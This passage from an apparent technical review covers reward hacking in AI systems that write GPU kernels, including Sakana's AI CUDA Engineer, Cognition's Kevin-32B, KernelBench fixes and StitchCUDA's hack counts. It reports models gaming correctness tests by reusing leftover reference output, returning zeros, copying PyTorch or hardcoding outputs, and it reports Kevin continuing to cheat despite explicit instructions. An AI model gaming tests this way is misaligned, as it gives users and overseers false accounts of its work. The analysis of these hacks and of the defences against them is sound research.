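Three months before Kevin's release, the Japanese company Sakana AI had publicly run into these problems. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that beat or matched PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks. The project's web page advertised speedups of up to 381x on some operations.

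The system asked existing models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, for new kernels rather than training a model. It tested the kernels and put up to five of the correct ones into the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest. This selection can spread a hack just as reinforcement learning can, because a kernel that passes the test by cheating can become an example for later attempts.

Sakana had caught some of this before publication. Gareth Halfacree's news report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), mentions early results that the company threw out because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. This sounds very much like the memory fault Cognition's team fixed. After publication, an outside user, @main_horse on Twitter, tested the kernels and helped identify the memory exploit that let the system skip the correctness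 check.

Sakana's accounts differ slightly on how often this happened. The company wrote "in a small percentage of cases" in the amended paper and "in a number of cases" in its public statement, which Halfacree reproduces. It added in the statement that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized and promised to revise its results.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Their tables list 88 such tasks, 69 of them on Level 2. They list most of these because Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the reference inefficient. Other tasks have outputs that barely change with the input,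 or that are all very close to zero. KernelBench's tolerance for errors was 0.01, so if every correct value lies within 0.01 of zero, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros.

The two worked examples are less clearly cheating than the term "reward hacking" suggests. One kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch. The reference multiplies by the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, while the new kernel just scales each row, which is a real improvement over a poor baseline. The other kernel, with a 124x speedup, handles a task that averages a tensor down to a single channel and then applies softmax across that channel. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so for a single number the answer is always 1. The kernel writes in the 1 and never uses the convolution it has computed, so the compiler can delete that computation. The kernel's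 output is correct for every input, and the flaw is in the task.

Kevin's training tasks came from the same 200, with only ten from each level left out, so they must have included at least 68 of the 88. Larger tensors don't fix a softmax over one number, and the repairs that Baronio and colleagues list don't address that kind of fault. Some of Kevin's training reward may therefore have come from noticing that a task was degenerate. A programmer should notice that too, but it isn't the skill the team wanted to train.

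Other researchers still treat Sakana's published kernels with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used them in a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, it took the fastest supposedly correct kernel, and if a review found gaming or only PyTorch code, it rejected that kernel and moved on to the next fastest.

### KernelBench v0.1

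The benchmark's maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab addressed many of these faults in version 0.1. They credit Cognition, Sakana and the evaluation group METR, among others, with helping to find the faults. Their list of common hacks includes programs without real CUDA, kernels that the program never calls, kernels that do nothing and rely on the reference's leftover output, and work that isn't timed because it runs on another stream.

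They resized the Level 1 and 2 tasks, aiming for each to take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. The ReLU task went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97, which makes launch overhead negligible. They also repaired tasks whose operations canceled out, including those that averaged the data down to one value and then applied a softmax. A new tool can draw test inputs from several random distributions, though the default is still the normal distribution.

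The maintainers report that new exploits appear after they patch the known ones, and they recommend inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that some hacks can pass stricter tests. It used a faster PyTorch baseline and hidden tests with four input distributions, and 453 kernels from five models passed and still beat PyTorch. An audit with two language models as judges then confirmed that six of these kernels, a little over 1%, were hacks.

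Version 0.1 also offers a way to spot impossible timings. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at the GPU's peak memory speed. The larger of these two times is the minimum, so if a kernel appears to finish faster, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel isn't doing the work.

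The limit has to reflect the work the task actually requires. A limit based on a full matrix multiplication would wrongly flag Sakana's diagonal-matrix kernel, which does far less arithmetic. The test also can't detect hacks that show little or no speedup, such as the ReLU copied from PyTorch in Cognition's early runs.

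## Reported speedups and later outside tests

With its checks in place, Cognition tested Kevin on 100 tasks it had not seen in training. Kevin solved many more of them than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. The paper's abstract reports a mean speedup of 1.10x over PyTorch Eager, although a typical Kevin kernel is slower than PyTorch.

### The 100-task test

Twenty of the 100 tasks were the KernelBench tasks left out of training, ten each from Levels 1 and 2. Baronio and colleagues built the other 80 using the method behind Level 2. They sampled one compute-heavy operator, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication, and two to five other operators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a PyTorch program that combined them and chose the tensor sizes. The team kept a program only if it took more than 0.1 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 and its sequence of operators was new, and they inspected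 each one by hand. In all, 90 tasks were sequences of operators, where fusion can help.

Each model produced 16 separate trajectories of eight turns per task, or 128 kernels. A trajectory counts as correct if it contains at least one correct kernel. Its speedup is that of its fastest correct kernel, or 0x if it has none. The paper reports these results in several ways:

- **best@16** takes the best of the 16 trajectories on each task, which amounts to the best of 128 kernels.
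- **avg@16** takes the average of the 16, which is roughly what a user could expect from running one trajectory.
- **fast_1** is the share of tasks with a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, and **fast_1.5** raises the bar to 1.5x.

The table gives the best@16 results. The last column is the mean speedup divided by the share of tasks solved, which gives the average speedup on solved tasks.

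| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup | fast_1 | fast_1.5 | Mean speedup on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | 82% | 1.10x | 43% | 20% | 1.3x |
| Single-turn RL model | 82% | 0.85x | 43% | 16% | 1.0x |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 0.53x | 23% | 10% | 0.9x |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78x | 21% | 13% | 2.1x |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 27% | 0.30x | 9% | 4% | 1.1x |

Kevin's 1.10x speedup averages the fastest kernel for each task, counting the 18 tasks it failed to solve as zero. Its best kernel matched or beat PyTorch on 43 tasks and was correct but slower on another 39. Single trajectories did much worse, solving 46% of the tasks on average with a mean speedup of 0.40x. Only 15% of them produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch.

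Multi-turn training made Kevin's best kernels faster but did not help it solve more tasks. Kevin and the single-turn model both solved 82 tasks and matched PyTorch on 43. They differ mainly in large speedups, with Kevin reaching 1.5x on 20 tasks and the single-turn model on 16. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and a few very fast kernels could explain much of the gap between 0.85x and 1.10x.

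Kevin's lead over o4-mini came from solving more tasks. On the tasks it solved, o4-mini averaged a higher speedup than Kevin, though it may have solved the ones with the most room for improvement. Some of o4-mini's failures may also have been rule violations, because the evaluation applied the team's format and hacking checks to every model, but only Kevin and the single-turn model had trained under them. The paper doesn't break the failures down by cause.

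### What a failure should cost

Scoring a failure as 0x rather than 1x lowers the average speedup, although an engineer who gets a broken or slow kernel can keep the PyTorch code. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) accounts for this by using the reference when every attempt at a task was slower, so no task counts below 1x. It then takes the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a few very large speedups.

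The Kevin paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate METR's metric, but it gives enough to calculate a range for a simpler version, an ordinary average that counts any task below 1x as 1x. Kevin's speedups on the 100 tasks add up to 110. The 39 correct but slower kernels contribute between 0 and 39 of that, so the 43 kernels that matched or beat PyTorch contribute between 71 and 110. Counting the other 57 tasks as 1x each gives an average between 1.28x and 1.67x. The same calculation for o4-mini gives between 1.40x and 1.57x. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear which model would save an engineer more time.

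Baronio and colleagues note that each task has a fixed tensor size and that they measured the speedups on H200 GPUs, so a kernel might do better or worse on other sizes or hardware. For example, much of the speed of Kevin's showcased convolution kernel probably came from hard-coding the filter's size.

### Revising a kernel or starting again

With a budget of 128 kernels per task, a user can ask for 128 independent attempts or spend some of the budget on revisions. Baronio and colleagues compared three ways of dividing it:

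| Trajectories × turns | Kevin-32B | Single-turn RL model | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 0.65x, 76% solved | 0.70x, 73% | 0.42x, 54% |
| 32 × 4 | 1.02x, 83% | 0.81x, 79% | 0.47x, 52% |
| 16 × 8 | 1.10x, 82% | 0.85x, 82% | 0.53x, 57% |

All three models got higher speedups with more turns. Kevin gained the most, rising 0.45x (from 0.65x to 1.10x), compared with 0.15x for the single-turn model and 0.11x for QwQ-32B. When every attempt started from scratch, Kevin was slightly slower than the single-turn model, although it solved a few more tasks. This is good evidence that multi-turn training taught Kevin to use test results. Most of Kevin's gain came within the first four turns, the number it had trained on, but the next four still helped.

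The comparison holds the number of kernels constant, but not the compute or time needed to generate them. Prompts grow longer with each turn, and turns have to run one after another, whereas 128 independent attempts can run at once on enough GPUs. A user in a hurry might still prefer the independent attempts.

The team also varied the number of trajectories while keeping eight turns in each. Earlier research on mathematics problems had found that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model produces, so that the original model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. This may have happened to the single-turn model, whose results leveled off with more trajectories. Kevin's results kept improving, and did so faster than QwQ-32B's.

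### Kevin in the StitchCUDA tests

In March 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the released model in *StitchCUDA*, a paper on their rival system of the same name. The system divides the work among three language-model agents. A Planner breaks the program into subtasks, a Coder writes the CUDA code, and a Verifier tests it and suggests improvements. The Planner and Verifier use OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the Coder, the team trained Qwen3-32B, another model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with GRPO.

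They tested the system on 50 KernelBench tasks that they had kept out of their own training. They also ran Kevin and other models alone, and tried Kevin as StitchCUDA's Coder. CUDA experts reviewed the successful programs by hand and removed hacks. These are the results on an H200:

| Setup | Level 1 (20 tasks) | Level 2 (20 tasks) | Level 3 (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B alone | 9 solved, 0.62x | 10 solved, 0.53x | 2 solved, 0.34x |
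| GPT-5.2 alone | 10 solved, 0.60x | 9 solved, 0.63x | 2 solved, 0.48x |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 2 solved, 0.21x | none solved | none solved |
| StitchCUDA with Kevin-32B as Coder | 12 solved, 2.25x | 15 solved, 0.77x | 5 solved, 0.32x |
| StitchCUDA with its own trained Coder | 18 solved, 3.54x | 18 solved, 1.82x | 9 solved, 1.50x |

Kevin alone solved 48% of the Level 1 and 2 tasks, compared with 82% in Cognition's test. The average for single trajectories in Cognition's test was 46%, so much of the drop is probably due to fewer attempts. The number of attempts isn't entirely clear, because Li and colleagues say every baseline had 15 iterations but also describe the models running alone as "single-shot".

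On Levels 1 and 2, Kevin solved as many tasks as GPT-5.2, a much newer general model. But Kevin had trained on 180 of the 200 tasks in those levels, so it had probably seen about 36 of the 40 tested. Level 3 avoids this problem because Kevin trained on none of it, and Kevin did poorly there. Its Level 3 speedup was 0.34x, or 0.18x against references that used PyTorch's compiler.

### Hacking by the released model

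While running these tests, Li and colleagues noticed that Kevin often cheated. They added instructions to write at least one custom kernel and not to copy PyTorch's operators or hardcode the output, but Kevin kept cheating. The experts then counted hacks by four different Coders inside StitchCUDA over 15 rounds per task. A program counted as a hack if it used only PyTorch or hardcoded the output.

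| Coder | Tasks with hacks in some rounds | Tasks with hacks in all 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Qwen3-32B, without further training | 10 of 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on correctness and speedup | 16 of 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with StitchCUDA's full reward | 8 of 50 | 0 |

One of Kevin's hacks was on a Level 1 task, a transposed 3D convolution. Kevin's program creates PyTorch's ready-made layer and applies it to the input, like the copied ReLU from Cognition's early experiments. The program's measured speedup was 1.004x, so Kevin's training formula would have given it a score of about 1.3 if it had passed the format check.

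Li and colleagues think the format check missed some hacks during training, and the reward then reinforced them. They had tried format checks and found them either too loose to catch subtle hacks or so strict that they rejected good kernels. The explanation is plausible, particularly since Kevin had probably trained on that task, where code of this kind should have scored zero every time.

But the test can't confirm it. Kevin was trained from QwQ-32B, not Qwen3-32B, and QwQ-32B might have hacked just as often in the same system. Kevin's training prompt also specified CUDA code inside a Python file, whereas the Coder prompt printed in the StitchCUDA paper specifies a separate CUDA file and no Python. The unfamiliar format may have made Kevin fall back on PyTorch more often.

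The comparison among the Qwen3-32B versions is cleaner because all three start from the same model. The number of tasks with hacks rose from 10 to 16 after training on correctness and speedup, which Kevin's reward also measures. With 50 tasks, that increase could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 10 and Kevin's 22 probably isn't. The paper's text gives 10 instead of 16, which would mean no increase, but the counts for the three levels add up to 16, so the text is probably wrong.

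Another weakness of the counts is that the people who made them had a competing system to promote. A task also counts the same whether the Coder cheated in one round or in 14, so the share of rounds with cheating is unknown. Still, every Coder had the same 15 chances to cheat, and the four tasks on which Kevin cheated every time are hard to dismiss as occasional slips.

Li and colleagues don't count partial fusion as hacking, because the model has written a real kernel. They call it degenerate behavior, and they found many cases. On a task with a convolution, a ReLU and a bias, Kevin fused the ReLU and the bias but left the convolution to PyTorch, even though the Verifier had told it to work on the convolution. Cognition had tightened its format checks to prevent this, so the released model's record would be worse by Cognition's own standard.

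Li and colleagues attribute this behavior partly to rewards like Kevin's, which favor a slow but correct kernel over an ambitious one with a small mistake. They often found remarks in the tested models' reasoning that PyTorch's convolution would be hard to beat, which they interpret as a lack of confidence. The remarks may also be an accurate judgment by a model that can't write a better convolution, since the researchers never saw Kevin use tensor cores, the GPU's specialized units for matrix arithmetic.

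### Rewarding more than correctness and speed

StitchCUDA's answer to both problems was to have a language model grade the code. During training, Qwen3-32B scores each program from 1 to 5 on four criteria: avoiding hacks, using advanced CUDA techniques, covering many of the operators, and following instructions. The training program converts the total into a number r between −0.5 and 0.5 and calculates the reward:

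R = [correct] · [no major hack] · min((speedup + 0.3)(1 + r), 5)

The first part keeps Kevin's formula, including the 0.3. The grade can raise or lower the reward by up to half. A program that replaces only a ReLU, runs at 1.05x and gets the lowest grades earns 0.68. An ambitious kernel that runs at 0.8x but gets top grades earns 1.65, so the reward encourages difficult optimizations even before they produce a speedup. The cap of 5 limits the effect of false speedups, like the cap in *Dr. Kernel*.

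Without the rubric, the trained Coder solved 50% of Level 3 tasks instead of 90%, and its mean speedup at that level was 0.46x instead of 1.50x. Hacking was also about twice as common, according to the table. Even with the rubric, the Coder hacked 8 of 50 tasks, only slightly fewer than the 10 for Qwen3-32B before training. The rubric may mainly have stopped reinforcement learning from making hacking more common.

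A graded rubric also depends on what its authors consider good work. Li and colleagues showcase a program for a Transformer block and report its speedup as 3.75x in one place and 2.7x in another. The program calls Nvidia's cuBLASLt library for some of the matrix multiplications, leaves attention and layer normalization to PyTorch, and contains no hand-written kernel. It does much of the arithmetic in 16-bit precision although the inputs are 32-bit. This is sensible engineering, and the rubric explicitly rewards cuBLASLt and mixed precision. But the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab counts library calls without custom CUDA as a hack, and SOL-ExecBench rejects reduced precision. Hacking rates from different projects are therefore hard to compare.

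*Dr. Kernel*'s safeguards, the profiler check and the reward for kernels that take up much of the GPU time, rely on measurement instead of a grader's judgment. Both would help against the hacks found while fine-tuning GPT-5. The profiler check would catch a kernel that never runs, but not one that runs and just passes along PyTorch's output. A pass-through kernel would usually use little GPU time, though, so it would earn little of the extra reward.

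### Kernel writing in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading kernel-writing systems used many agents at once and far more computing power than Kevin's test allowed. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's public leaderboards on 11 November. It produced correct kernels for all 235 of the benchmark's problems, and on the 209 with public rankings they ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline on Nvidia's B200 GPU. A controlling language model chooses an earlier kernel to improve or a new design to try, and gives each agent a direction. Separate checks decide which kernels are correct, and the system stores every correct kernel in an archive outside the model.

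Companies that build AI products have reported similar progress. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran a group of agents for three weeks on 235 problems and got a geometric-mean speedup of 38%. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares kernels written by agents with the company's own megakernels, which combine a model's many operations into one kernel. On a small Llama model, the agents' version generated 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than the hand-written version's 1,649.

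These figures aren't directly comparable with Kevin's 1.10x because the tasks, baselines and GPUs differ, but they are relevant to the Kevin team's argument that the underlying model limits what a search can achieve. Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the limit was how quickly the system could make reliable measurements rather than the number of agents.

Cognition moved on to models for general software engineering. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists Kevin among the company's "early attempts at agentic RL" (reinforcement learning for models that act over many steps). Kevin's successors start from much larger models. The latest, announced on 24 November in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026), builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reward hacking has remained a concern. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio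 and colleagues, 2026) describes modifying training tasks to prevent it, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes using earlier versions of the model to make the automatic checks progressively stricter.
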